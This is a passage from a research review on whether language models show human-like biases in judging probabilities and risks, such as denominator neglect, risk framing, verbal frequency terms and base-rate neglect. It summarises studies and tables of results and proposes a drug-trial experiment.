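This result is only mildly encouraging because the question has no version in which the large tray is the better choice. The small tray is also listed first among the answers, so a model that always picked the first answer would look perfectly rational. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) uses the same survey and analyses the marble question as a single proportion, with no second condition for comparison. Dale and colleagues' experiment with people, in which the large urn was sometimes the better choice, shows how much that comparison can change the conclusion.

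*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a denominator question from a 2014 test for people by Toplak, West and Stanovich. Zhou and colleagues gave it to 20 models, from the 6-billion-parameter ChatGLM2 to GPT-4o, scored each model from 0 to 1, and compared the scores with the human score. GPT-4o, GPT-4, DeepSeek v2.5 and the two larger Qwen2.5 models were less biased than people on most of the decision-making tasks. The paper names two exceptions, the tendency to rate oneself above average and one form of base-rate neglect, which implies that these five models did better than people on denominators.

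All 20 models date from 2022 to 2024. The benchmark's sample prompts include the instruction to "act like a participant in this survey", so some of the ambiguity of the twin studies remains. Zhou and colleagues changed names and numbers in three of the tests to check whether models had memorised familiar questions, but they didn't do this for the denominator question.

Even a perfect score on these questions would not show how a model judges a ratio given on its own, because they all ask it to compare two. A model can answer them by working out both percentages and seeing that 10% is more than 8%. But news reports and drug leaflets often give a single ratio, such as "400 of the 10,000 patients had side effects", and the reader has to decide how worrying it is. There is no second ratio to compare it with and no correct answer, so arithmetic does less to prevent bias.

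### The same saving on a cheap item and a dear one

The closest thing to a test of relative against absolute figures is another question from Toubia and colleagues' survey, about shopping. Everyone could save the same amount by driving to a different store, but for some people the saving was on a calculator and for others on a more expensive jacket. People were more willing to drive when the saving was a larger share of the price, and so were the GPT-4.1-mini twins.

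This resembles rating a drug by its relative risk reduction and ignoring how many people it helps. The shopping result is better evidence of bias than a comparison between "50% lower risk" and "1 in 10,000 fewer cases", because the shoppers know both the price and the saving. But the model was again playing a person, and how it decides whether to drive across town for a bargain may not reflect how it would judge a medical trial.

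*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* includes a comparison closer to medicine, between a description that gives a percentage (98%) and one that gives a number of lives (500). A repeat uses 95% instead of 98%. The aim is to find out when simulated answers can replace human ones, so the standard is how closely the twins match people. A twin that is swayed by the format just as its human counterpart is would meet that standard while being a poor judge of evidence.

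### Totals and lists

Frequencies can also be given as totals or as lists of individual events. In *Exploring Cognitive Biases in LLM Predictions*, Zaroukian compared the two formats using GPT-4o mini. Each prompt described either 100 coin flips or 100 draws from a bag of balls, with the ball put back each time. One outcome had come up 70 times and the other 30. Half of the prompts gave these totals, and the other half listed all 100 results in order. The model then predicted either the next result or the next ten, for a total of 320 responses.

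GPT-4o mini nearly always named the more common outcome when it had to make one prediction. When it had to make ten, it named that outcome 81% of the time for the coin and 84% for the ball. If the more common outcome occurs 70% of the time, naming it every time would be right 70% of the time on average, while naming it 81% of the time would be right about 62% of the time.

Whether the prompt used totals or lists made no significant difference overall in the ten-result predictions. But there was a significant interaction between format and story, with format having a different effect for coins than for balls. Testing only one story could therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about the other. Zaroukian suggests that the model may have learned from its training text to expect coins to be fair, but formed no such expectation about balls in a bag.

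The lists also tested counting, and GPT-4o mini failed. It usually summarised the list before making its predictions, and the summary was wrong. In one example, it counted 62 black balls and 48 white ones, which makes 110. A model that miscounts is working from different facts, so the result gives little evidence of how a model treats "70 of 100" compared with "70%".

Evidence from newer models is limited. In Mikaelson and colleagues' gambles, rewordings such as "5 in 10 times" for "50%" usually left the choices of GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 unchanged. But 50% is among the easiest probabilities to understand, and most medical risks are much smaller, so the result may not extend to them.

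### What "rare" means

Patients learn about many risks in words and have to supply the numbers themselves. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) gives the example of processed meat, which the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified as a Group 1 carcinogen in 2015. The grouping is based on whether something can cause cancer, not on how much it raises the risk. The announcement caused widespread alarm, largely because it didn't make that difference clear.

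The European Commission's recommendations for drug labels set an upper limit on how often a side effect described as "rare", "uncommon" or "common" occurs. Nicholas Jackson, Jessica Ancker and a colleague tested four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2.0, Gemini 2.0 and ChatGPT-4o) on patients' questions and found that the models' numbers were far higher, according to a Vanderbilt Health news release.

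| Word | European Commission: up to | Models' average: up to | The Commission's word for the models' figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 4% | Common |
| Uncommon | 1% (1 in 100) | 12% | Very common |
| Common | 10% (1 in 10) | 36% | Very common |

The models' upper limit for "rare" is 4%, which is 40 times the official limit of 0.1%. If a chatbot tells a patient that a "rare" side effect affects up to 4% of people, a risk of 1 in 1,000 looks like 1 in 25.

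The four models varied a lot, which the averages don't show. The averages also exclude answers that gave no number, which were more common when the question sounded anxious or the medical problem was severe. Earlier research by Ancker's team found that patients prefer numbers.

These figures show how models define words like "rare", but not how they interpret them in someone else's text. A model might define "rare" as "up to 4%" when a patient asks, yet interpret it correctly in a drug leaflet, where the official meaning applies. Researchers could test this by giving a model two versions of the same leaflet, one with words and one with the matching numbers, and asking it to estimate how many of 10,000 patients would be affected.

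### Which numbers reach the patient

A model can also omit the numbers altogether. In *Explicit Prompting Unlocks Evidence Transfer in LLM-Generated Medical Risk Summaries*, Ahamed, Ash and Matthews asked ChatGPT to explain the risks of six procedures, including chemotherapy, CT scans and liver biopsy, to an average patient. For each procedure, they had a Harvard Health article for patients and a scientific paper with numbers the article lacked.

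When ChatGPT-4 had only the scientific paper, it left out every percentage. The chemotherapy paper reported weakness in 95% of patients, fatigue in 90%, nausea in 77%, hair loss in 76% and vomiting in 75%. In ChatGPT's version, patients "may feel very tired or weak, have nausea, vomiting, or lose their hair", although "may" usually suggests something less likely than 95%.

Given both documents and the same general request, ChatGPT-4 included none of the 30 figures that the researchers were looking for. When the prompt named both files and said that the summary could include useful details from the scientific paper, ChatGPT-4 included 27. GPT-5 gave nearly the same results.

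The researchers ran each prompt once per model, and a second person checked the scoring for only one of the six procedures. Still, a change from 0 to 27 out of 30 is too large to be due to chance, and the remedy is easy to apply. The study doesn't show whether ChatGPT is more likely to use some formats than others, because the researchers recorded whether a figure appeared, not whether the model had turned an absolute risk into a relative one. They also didn't ask the model how serious the risks were, so it could have judged them correctly and left out the numbers because the prompt asked for something easy to understand.

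### An experiment that would answer the question

The missing experiment is simple to design. Suppose that in a five-year trial of an invented drug, 4% of people without the drug and 3% of people who took it had a heart attack. The drug must be invented because a model may remember the results of a real one. There are five ways to report this result, and the fifth has a small and a large version.

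| Format | What the model reads | What it can work out from this alone |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reduction | The drug cut the risk by 25% | Neither risk |
| Absolute reduction | The drug cut the risk by 1 percentage point | The difference, but neither risk |
| Number needed to treat | 100 people must take it for one to avoid a heart attack | The difference, but neither risk |
| Both risks | The risk fell from 4% to 3% | Everything |
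| Counts, small denominator | 3 in every 100 had a heart attack instead of 4 | Everything |
| Counts, large denominator | 300 in every 10,000 had a heart attack instead of 400 | Everything |

Each of the six versions would appear with and without the sentence "Among people who did not take the drug, 4% had a heart attack," making twelve prompts. With the sentence, all six versions contain the same information, so a consistent model should rate the drug's benefit the same in each. In the last three rows, the sentence only repeats information already given, so these rows serve as a control for the effect of repetition.

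Without the sentence, a higher rating for the relative version would not be evidence of bias. A 25% reduction could mean a fall from 40% to 30%, which spares one person in 10, or from 0.04% to 0.03%, which spares one in 10,000. The model has to guess the starting risk. Write $p_0$ for that risk and $r$ for the relative reduction. The benefit it should expect is

$$r \times E(p_0)$$

where $E(p_0)$ is the average of the starting risks it considers possible, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. If heart patients in trials usually have a risk of about 12%, say, a sensible model expects a reduction of 0.25 × 12 = 3 percentage points. It should then rate "25% lower" above "1 percentage point lower", even though both describe the same trial. The researcher can check this by asking the model, in a separate conversation, what starting risk it would assume.

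Two of the versions can be compared fairly even without the starting risk. "1 percentage point" and "100 people must take it" are equivalent, because either figure can be calculated from the other. If a model rates one above the other, the difference comes from the format, not from assumptions about the patients.

The versions with counts need more care, because a larger denominator can be a good reason to change one's mind. If 4 of 100 untreated patients and 3 of 100 treated patients had heart attacks, the difference of one percentage point could easily be luck, since its standard error is about 2.6 points. If the counts were 400 and 300 out of 10,000 per group, the difference would be the same but its standard error would be about 0.26 points. Luck would then be a very unlikely explanation, and a model would be right to find the second trial more convincing. All versions should therefore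 state the same trial size, for example 10,000 people per group, and change only the unit of reporting, from "in every 100" to "in every 10,000".

Researchers who test for denominator neglect need to distinguish it from the opposite mistake, ignoring sample size. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) includes a question about that mistake, in which two urns have the same percentage of red beads. One urn holds 10 beads and the other 100, with 9 draws from the small urn and 15 from the large one. A model trained to ignore large numbers might do well on the trays of marbles and badly on this question.

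The wording of the rating question matters too. "How effective is the drug?" could mean "What share of heart attacks does it prevent?", which is 25% whatever the starting risk. "How much would patients like those in the trial benefit, from 0 to 10?" is clearer. Researchers should also ask the model, in a separate conversation, how many of 1,000 such patients would avoid a heart attack because they took the drug. The correct answer is 10, unless the prompt gives only the relative reduction, in which case the number can't be determined. If a model answers correctly in every format but still gives different ratings, the format is affecting its ratings even though it can work out the benefit. A model that gets the arithmetic wrong has a different problem, which a calculator might fix.

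One drug isn't enough, for the same reason that one outbreak isn't. With 40 drugs for different illnesses and ten runs of each of the twelve prompts for each drug, each model would give 4,800 ratings. If the gap between two formats varied from drug to drug with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average gap would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.3 points. That is precise enough to detect an effect as large as the one Marcatto and colleagues found in physicians, who rated the relative version with a stated starting risk 1.02 points above the absolute version on a scale from −3 to 3. This difference corresponds to 1.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

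A second set of prompts could raise the risks to 40% without the drug and 30% with it. The relative reduction is still 25%, but the drug now helps ten times as many people, so the model should rate its benefit higher. If the rating rises with the wording "from 40% to 30%" but not with "25% lower" followed by the 40% starting risk, the model isn't using the starting risk it was given in the second wording.

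## Do models neglect base rates?

The leading models of the past few years rarely neglect a base rate when the prompt states it along with all the other numbers needed for the calculation. They make more mistakes when they have to recall the base rate, or when the prompt states it but also describes someone who fits a stereotype. Calculating with a base rate, recalling one, and using one despite a vivid description are different abilities, and a model can have one without the others.

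### One model, with and without the numbers

GPT-4's answers to five medical cases illustrate the difference. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 how likely a disease was before and after a test. They ran each prompt 100 times and compared the answers with those of 553 clinicians. Four cases described a patient, and the fifth was a basic statistics question. The table gives the median answers.

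| Case | Correct, before test | GPT-4, before test | Correct, after positive test | GPT-4, after positive test | Clinicians, after positive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics question | – | – | 2% | 2% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 1% | 3–9% | 8% | 50% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 1–4% | 3% | 2–11% | 69% | 70% |
| Pneumonia | 25–42% | 72% | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–1% | 26% | 0–8% | 90% | 80% |

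GPT-4 answered the statistics question correctly, while most clinicians were far off. The correct answer is low because, as in the mammography problem, most positive results come from healthy people when a disease is rare.

GPT-4 did much worse when given only a description. The last case mentioned a urinary tract infection, but the patient had bacteria in the urine without symptoms. Some clinicians noticed this, but GPT-4's answers did not reflect it. After a positive test, it put the probability of infection at 90%, when the correct figure was at most 8%.

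Odds help to show where such an answer goes wrong. The odds of something are its probability divided by the probability that it isn't so, which makes a probability of 75% the same as odds of 3. In this form, Bayes' rule is one multiplication:

$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(D \mid H)}{P(D \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The fraction measures the strength of the evidence and doesn't depend on the base rate. In the urinary case, GPT-4 went from 26% (odds of 0.35) to 90% (odds of 9), so it treated the positive test as multiplying the odds by about 26. Starting from 0.5%, the same multiplication would have given 11%, close to the correct range. Most of the error therefore came from the starting probability.

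The heart case went wrong differently. GPT-4 started from 3%, which was correct, but going from 3% to 69% multiplies the odds by about 72. The correct ranges imply a factor of only 2 or 3. GPT-4 either greatly overestimated the test or stopped using the base rate it had just supplied. (These factors are approximate, because they combine median answers.)

The breast cancer answers look good, but the models may have memorized them. The base rate of 1% and the answer of about 8% match the textbook mammography problem, and this patient's correct base rate was lower.

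### When the prompt gives every number

Early chatbots were erratic even when they had all the numbers. Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, gave a mammography problem to ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard in March 2023, then reran the test in August, adding GPT-4. In March, ChatGPT-3.5 used Bayes' rule and got the right answer, while Bard repeated the base rate. In August, Bard and GPT-4 got it right and ChatGPT-3.5 got it wrong.

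Talboy and Fuller then removed the numbers from the question but still asked for a numerical answer. Bard gave 80%, the share of cancers that the test detects, which is typical base-rate neglect. Both GPT models made the opposite mistake of ignoring the test result, and gave 10%, which Talboy and Fuller identify as the base rate.

Talboy and Fuller's figures contain an error. They give 7.7% as the correct answer to a problem in which 10% of women have cancer and the test detects 80% of cancers, but that answer would require more positive tests than women. The usual version of the problem has a base rate of 10 in 1,000, or 1%, so the 10% may be a slip. The prompts told the models to imagine being a human without reference materials, so some of their mistakes may have been imitations of human ones.

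In a larger test the following year, GPT-4 showed all but one of the ten biases in Wang and Redelmeier's medical cases, and the exception was base-rate neglect. That case involved a positive result on a viral screening test, and Petrova explains that the disease was common in one version and uncommon in the other. Wang and Redelmeier report that GPT-4 corrected for false positives in 94% of answers to one version and 93% of answers to the other. This is a looser standard than getting the number right, but a model that ignored the base rate would probably not have met it so often.

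Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, found a wide gap between strong and weak models. They put 16 probability questions to 15 models in August 2024. In one, a witness says that an attacker was at least 185 cm tall. Only 15% of the city's population is that tall, and the witness judges height correctly 80% of the time. The probability that the attacker was tall is

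$$\frac{0.15 \times 0.80}{0.15 \times 0.80 + 0.85 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.12}{0.29} \approx 41\%$$

The five strongest models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, got this right 96% of the time on average. The mid-priced models got it right 67% of the time, and the small or older ones 11%. In earlier research, fewer than 35% of people solved similar problems.

The strong models did worst, scoring 39%, on a question that adds a second witness, who is right 70% of the time and says the attacker was short. But Li and Rui accepted only answers between 40% and 43%, as if the second witness didn't matter. If the two witnesses make mistakes independently, the correct answer is 23%, so at least some of the answers marked wrong were probably right.

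Newer models can still neglect base rates. *DIAG* (2026), a paper about training models in mathematics, describes a factory where machine A makes 60% of the items, 5% of them defective, and machine B makes 40%, 3% of them defective. A student model, which learns from a stronger one, was asked for the probability that a defective item came from A. It used only the defect rates and answered 5/8, or 62.5%, instead of the correct 5/7, or 71.4%. It then checked its work by adding 5/8 and 3/8 to get 1, a check that passes whatever the base rates are.

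An error of nine points is easy to mistake for a slip. If machine A made only 1% of the items, the same shortcut would still give 62.5%, but the correct answer would be 1.7%. A test with an extreme base rate therefore makes neglect much easier to detect.

Models may also do well on standard problems because they have seen so many of them. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, avoided this by inventing proteins and laboratory experiments, with random probabilities connecting the two. Each prompt gave the model a starting probability for each of eight protein types, the rules for what each experiment was likely to show, and the results so far. The model then had to update the probabilities.

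Without a reasoning phase, all five models tested gave answers far from those Bayes' rule gives. The newer ones often picked the right protein but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning switched on, two versions of Google's Gemma 4 and one of Qwen 3.6 came close to the exact answers, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic. In a harder version that has no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results. When it could run code, it wrote a real simulation and came close to the correct probabilities. The study measures the whole calculation, so it doesn't show how much of the error without reasoning came from neglecting the starting probabilities.

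### How reasoning models work through a problem

A reasoning model's written steps can show which method it used. Araya (2025) examined these steps for a puzzle designed for schoolchildren in *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases*. In the puzzle, a girl hides a card, placing it next to a cat 90% of the time. The cat says, "It is not next to me." The cat lies 20% of the time when the card is next to it, and 10% of the time when it isn't. The solver has to decide whether the card is next to the cat.

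This is easy to work out with natural frequencies. In 100 cases, the card is next to the cat 90 times, and in 18 of those the cat lies and says it isn't. In the other 10 cases, the cat truthfully says the card isn't next to it 9 times. The cat therefore denies being next to the card 27 times, and in 18 of those, or two thirds, the card is next to it.

None of the three models Araya tested in February 2025 used natural frequencies unprompted. DeepSeek R1 used Bayes' rule and got the right answer. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that the cat was probably telling the truth, which neglects the base rate. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered twice. The first time it relied on the 90% and was right, but it ignored what the cat said, so its reasoning was no better than the second time, when it accepted the cat's statement and was wrong.

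Araya then told the models to use natural frequencies. Only o3-mini did so properly, after solving the problem with Bayes' rule. Gemini reached the right conclusion by a faulty argument. DeepSeek wrote more than 7,000 words, kept returning to percentages, and calculated 50% instead of the correct 67%, though it still chose the right hiding place.

Araya regards this as a bias towards symbolic reasoning, and it matters for teaching because natural frequencies help people follow an explanation. But a model that calculates correctly with percentages hasn't made a mistake. The evidence is also thin, since it comes from one puzzle with one or two runs per prompt. The prompt disguised the probability problem as a picture puzzle in which the models also had to calculate distances from coordinates, which may have caused some of the errors.

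### When a description points the other way

Evidence often comes as a description without percentages, and psychologists use lawyer-engineer problems to study how people handle it. In the original version, people read that a group contains 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, or the reverse. They then read about Jack, a randomly chosen member who is careful, has no interest in politics, and enjoys carpentry and mathematical puzzles. Finally, they estimate the probability that he is an engineer.

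Kahneman and Tversky found that the make-up of the group made no difference to people's answers. Respondents in Toubia and colleagues' recent survey gave the base rate some weight, but too little. Their average estimate was 52% when the group had 30 engineers and 68% when it had 70. The odds of the second estimate are about 1.9 times those of the first, whereas Bayes' rule requires a factor of 5.4.

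A single answer to such a problem is hard to mark, because nobody knows how strongly the description points to engineering. In *Using Large Language Models to Estimate Belief Strength in Reasoning*, Beucler, Purcell and colleagues measured the strength of stereotypes for shorter items, such as "There are 995 politicians and 5 nurses. Person 'L' is kind." They had GPT-4 rate from 0 to 100 how well each of 66 adjectives fits a typical member of each of 58 groups, and averaged 20 ratings for each combination. They defined the strength of a stereotype as the natural logarithm of the ratio between two groups' average ratings for the same adjective. For example, if "nerdy" scores 80 for programmers and 10 for construction workers, the strength is ln(80/10) = 2.08. Combining every pair of groups with every adjective gave 109,098 items.

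GPT-4's ratings correlated closely with the average ratings of 50 people (r = 0.88), and the strength scores predicted the choices of another 151 people. The scores also showed that the stereotypes used in earlier research varied widely in strength. "Loud" points strongly to a high-school coach over a librarian, with a strength of 2.17, while "helpful" barely separates a consultant from an aerobics instructor, at 0.02. Resisting the stereotype on the second item is therefore little evidence that a model can resist stronger ones.

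These scores can also help decide whether choosing the stereotyped group is a mistake. With 995 people in one group and 5 in the other, the base rate has a strength of ln(995/5) = 5.3, which easily outweighs the strongest stereotype in the earlier items. With 700 and 300, its strength is 0.85, less than the average of 0.97 for the stereotypes in those items. If the ratings were real frequencies, the stereotyped group would then be slightly more likely, and a test that marked this choice wrong would penalize correct reasoning. But stereotypes can be false, so the ratings indicate what people believe, not how common a trait is.

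Li and Rui found a way to test models without knowing how strong the description is. Their prompts described Jason, one of 100 professors, and asked for the probability that he taught computer science. In one version, 75 of the professors were computer scientists and 25 taught humanities, and in the other the numbers were reversed. The odds before reading the description are 3 in one version and 1/3 in the other. If $L$ is the unknown strength of the description, the ratio between the two final odds is

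$$\frac{3 \times L}{\frac{1}{3} \times L} = 9$$

whatever $L$ is. A model that uses the base rate should therefore give answers whose odds differ by a factor of 9.

Each cell in the table gives the average probability that Jason was a computer scientist, first with 75 computer scientists in the group and then with 25. The row for people comes from older studies, which used 70 and 30.

| Model | Neutral description | Description fits computer science | Description fits humanities |
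|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75%, 25% | 78%, 74% | 24%, 24% |
| GPT-4 | 75%, 25% | 82%, 79% | 21%, 20% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 75%, 25% | 76%, 65% | 21%, 17% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71%, 27% | 89%, 76% | 24%, 20% |
| Mistral Large | 75%, 50% | 84%, 77% | 30%, 30% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75%, 25% | 88%, 83% | 20%, 13% |
| People | 63%, 43% | 81%, 67% | 32%, 19% |

When the description was neutral, four of the six models repeated the base rate almost exactly, as they should. When Jason was described as enjoying coding and mathematical puzzles, the base rate had little effect, changing the odds by a factor of only 1.2 to 2.6.

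GPT-4o's two answers about the puzzle-loving Jason are inconsistent, though neither is clearly wrong alone. The 78% implies that the description multiplied the odds by 1.2, while the 74% implies that the same description multiplied them by 8.5. Li and Rui conclude that models have two ways of judging probability, one that follows Bayes' rule and one that goes by how much a person resembles a typical member of the group.

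Changing one word in the prompt was enough to make GPT-4o calculate. When the prompt asked it to "compute" rather than "indicate" its probability, its answers changed from 78% and 74% to 95% and 67%, and the odds differed by a factor of about 10. Asking for the "posterior probability", the technical term for a probability after seeing evidence, also worked. So GPT-4o could do the calculation, but the original wording didn't lead it to do so. In the witness problem, which stated every number, it calculated without being told to.

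Li and Rui suggest that training causes this split. Models learn to solve probability exercises from worked solutions, but they also learn from pairs of answers in which human raters preferred one. Comparing a good answer with a bad one teaches a model which features distinguish them, but not how common each kind is. Li and Rui present this as a conjecture and didn't test it.

Some tests that describe a person don't measure base-rate neglect. Talboy and Fuller described a shy, helpful man called Steve and asked which of five jobs he had. All three chatbots chose librarian. Talboy and Fuller count this as an error because they consider the five jobs equally likely when the prompt gives no base rates. But some jobs are far more common than others, and shyness may be real evidence, so treating the jobs as equally likely isn't correct either. The question labelled "base rate neglect" in *Behavioral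 Economics of AI* is the Linda problem, which asks whether a woman is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller and an active feminist, and can be answered without a base rate.

### When the model has to supply the base rate

Most questions people ask a chatbot don't include a base rate, so the model has to recall one. Li and Rui tested this using a description of Adam, a graduate student who is curious about plants, loves animals and enjoys puzzles. The models estimated the probability that he studied agricultural and veterinary science, business or computer science. In separate conversations, they estimated how many graduate students take each subject, how well the description would fit students in and outside that subject, and how similar Adam was to a typical student.

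GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent. Its estimates were that 4% of graduate students were in agricultural and veterinary science, and that the description had a 75% chance of fitting a student in that field and a 74% chance of fitting any other student. That makes the description very weak evidence, so by Bayes' rule Adam's probability of being in the field should have stayed at about 4%, but GPT-4o's answer was 62%. The other four models also gave this field the highest probability, though they rated it the least common.

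How far off the 62% is depends on which of the other answers is wrong. A love of animals is surely more common among future vets than among business students, so the 74% looks too high. If the description were ten times as likely to fit a student in the field as one outside it, the 4% would rise to 29%. It would have to be about 39 times as likely for the figure to reach 62%. The experiment therefore shows that the models' probabilities were inconsistent, but not what the correct probability is.

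Stronger instructions helped only a little. Li and Rui rewrote the prompt four times, each time emphasizing Bayes' rule more, and only the last version made GPT-4o calculate step by step. Its estimate for agricultural and veterinary science fell to 39%. But in the calculation it used base rates of 10% to 30% for the field, although it had given 2% to 4% in separate conversations. The description of Adam seems to have changed the base rate GPT-4o put into the formula, which limited how much using the correct formula could help.

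Filbry and colleagues found a similar problem with forecasts. When asked about related events in separate conversations, models usually gave probabilities that couldn't all be true. When all the questions were in the same conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself in three of 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) also found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to Bayes' rule when they used their own estimates to judge whether a man or a woman was the doctor. But both models assumed that no nurses perform surgery, which makes the base rate irrelevant once someone is known to have performed it.

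Models may recall base rates badly partly because how much people write about something is a poor guide to how common it is. The editorial *Large Language Models for medical applications* describes a study by Ríos-Hoyo and colleagues that tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 75 complex diagnostic cases. The models' success depended more on how often a disease appears in the medical literature than on how many people get it. The study supports this explanation only indirectly, because it tested whether the models could name the right disease, not whether they could estimate its probability.

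Coin flips allow a cleaner test, because the researcher knows the correct probability at every step. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave small open models phrases such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and measured how much probability they assigned to "heads" as the next word. Every model favoured heads. When the researchers added a sentence stating how often the coin lands on heads, models without instruction training still mostly gave heads a probability between 60% and 80%, whatever the stated figure. Versions trained to follow instructions did somewhat better, mainly when the figure was 0% or 100%.

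The models responded much more to examples. When the prompt listed actual flips, the models moved their probabilities towards the observed share of heads, roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but gave recent flips more weight than older ones. Gupta and colleagues conclude that most of the error comes from poor starting assumptions rather than faulty updating.

A model can update correctly and still give a wrong answer if it starts from a poor assumption. Suppose it starts as if it had already seen 7 heads in 10 flips, but the coin lands on heads only 20% of the time. After 10 more flips with 2 heads, the correct estimate from that starting point is (7 + 2)/(10 + 10) = 45%, still more than double the true figure. After 100 flips with 20 heads, it is 27/110, or about 25%. A patient with one test result is closer to the 10-flip case, so a poor starting assumption matters a great deal.

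These results come from models with at most 12 billion parameters, and the probability of the next word is not the same as a considered answer to a question. Larger models clearly use stated percentages in the witness problem. But the coin experiment suggests that a model does not necessarily take a base rate into account just because the prompt contains it.

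## Do the tests measure a real bias or something else?

Wording changes models' judgments, but the tests can mislead because a model may remember a famous problem, answer erratically, or pick an option because of its place in the list. Two wordings may also carry different information, in which case a model can be right to respond differently.

### Famous problems

The classic problems appear in textbooks and on web pages, often with the solution, so a model's training data probably includes them many times. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, tested how much this matters. They ran eight models, including ChatGPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, each with and without reasoning. Every version answered each of 70 probability exercises four times. Fifty were standard exercises from a university textbook, and 20 were counterintuitive ones,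 in which the obvious answer tends to be wrong.

The models' average accuracy was 0.96 on the standard exercises and 0.59 on the counterintuitive ones. Reasoning helped much more on the counterintuitive set, where ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning did best, at 0.84. The counterintuitive exercises may simply be harder, so the gap in accuracy isn't evidence of memorisation. In a more useful comparison, Avena and colleagues moved well-known paradoxes into new stories with the same probabilities. The models were almost perfect on nearly all the originals, but their performance fell by more than 20% on average on the disguised versions.

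Models can also give wrong answers by recalling the answer to a similar problem, as a variant of the Monty Hall problem shows. In the original, a car is behind one of three doors. You choose a door, the host opens another that doesn't hide the car, and you may switch. Switching wins two times out of three. In Avena and colleagues' version, the doors hide a car and two sheep, and you want one particular sheep, which only you can recognise. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens one of the other doors to show a sheep, and it isn't the one you want. Several models gave the original problem's answer, "switch", which is wrong here.

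To see why, imagine six games in which your door hides the special sheep, the ordinary sheep and the car twice each. When you have the special sheep, the host must show the ordinary one both times. When you have the ordinary sheep, the host must show the special one, which didn't happen. When you have the car, the host shows each sheep once. So the host shows the ordinary sheep in three games, and in two of them your door hides the special sheep.

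The 20% drop may understate the role of memory, because some of the stronger models recognised the original problems despite the disguise. A disguise can also make a problem harder, which would exaggerate the role of memory, and Avena and colleagues left one problem out of the comparison for that reason. The set is also small, with only twenty problems. If a model's score varied across problems with a standard deviation of 0.4, its average would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.18, too wide to rank models with similar scores.

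Older models show similar signs of having memorized problems. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave seven models classic problems in their original wording and in versions that people find easier. The models mostly did better on the originals. GPT-4 named the Monty Hall problem in nine of ten runs of the original and in none of the easier version. But a model doesn't always need the familiar wording to answer correctly. Imperatrice and colleagues gave Jev six well-known trick questions and three adapted ones, and it answered all nine correctly in all 500 runs.

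Remembering a problem that has a correct answer usually makes a model look better than it is. But a model that recognises a framing experiment might reproduce the human bias, because that bias is the famous result. Bose (2026) tested this in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* with gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Some prompts named the psychology experiment, and others presented the same choice as a routine task. The scenario was either the classic disease outbreak or an invented logistics failure. The table gives the framing gap in percentage points, from about 160 answers per frame.

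| Scenario | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Classic outbreak | 2 | 62 |
| Invented logistics failure | 2 | 79 |

The gap was larger for the invented scenario than for the classic outbreak, the opposite of what we would expect if the model were repeating the percentages from the original study. Bose suggests that the model may have learned what a framing experiment is supposed to show and acted accordingly. Consistent with this, the gaps in the right-hand column reversed, to −32 and −46 points, when the prompt also described the model as sceptical and comfortable disagreeing with others.

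Bose's experiment used one model and one scenario of each kind, and its result can't explain most of the framing effects in other studies. Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios don't mention an experiment, yet all six models had gaps of at least 27 points when given no extra information. Those scenarios copy the disease problem's structure, so a model could still have recognised it. But Zhang and colleagues' question about investing in a friend's startup doesn't resemble the disease problem, and its wording also changed the advice.

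The near-zero gaps in Bose's unnamed condition may also hide a framing effect. The model chose the certain option almost every time under both frames. Jev did the same in Imperatrice and colleagues' test, but loss wording still changed the probabilities behind its choices.

### Erratic answers

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi ran twelve tasks ten times on each model and also found that the same model often answered a task correctly in one run and wrongly in another. Most of the wrong answers weren't typical human errors. By their counts, human-like errors made up 22% of GPT-4's wrong answers and 37% of Claude 2's, the highest share of any model. In one run, the reasoning from Google's Bard correctly identified two letters to turn over, but its final answer gave only one of them.

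These models date from 2023 or earlier, and none of the tasks was a gain-loss problem. Still, if a model answers erratically, two prompts will often get different answers even when the frame has no effect.

Repeated runs can separate the two. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities that a model picks the certain option under gain and loss wording. Two runs of one prompt disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability for that prompt. A gain run and a loss run disagree with probability $q_1(1-q_2) + q_2(1-q_1)$. Subtracting the average disagreement within a frame from the disagreement between frames gives

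$$q_1(1-q_2) + q_2(1-q_1) - \left[q_1(1-q_1) + q_2(1-q_2)\right] = (q_1-q_2)^2$$

The remainder is the square of the framing gap, so it is zero if the frame has no effect.

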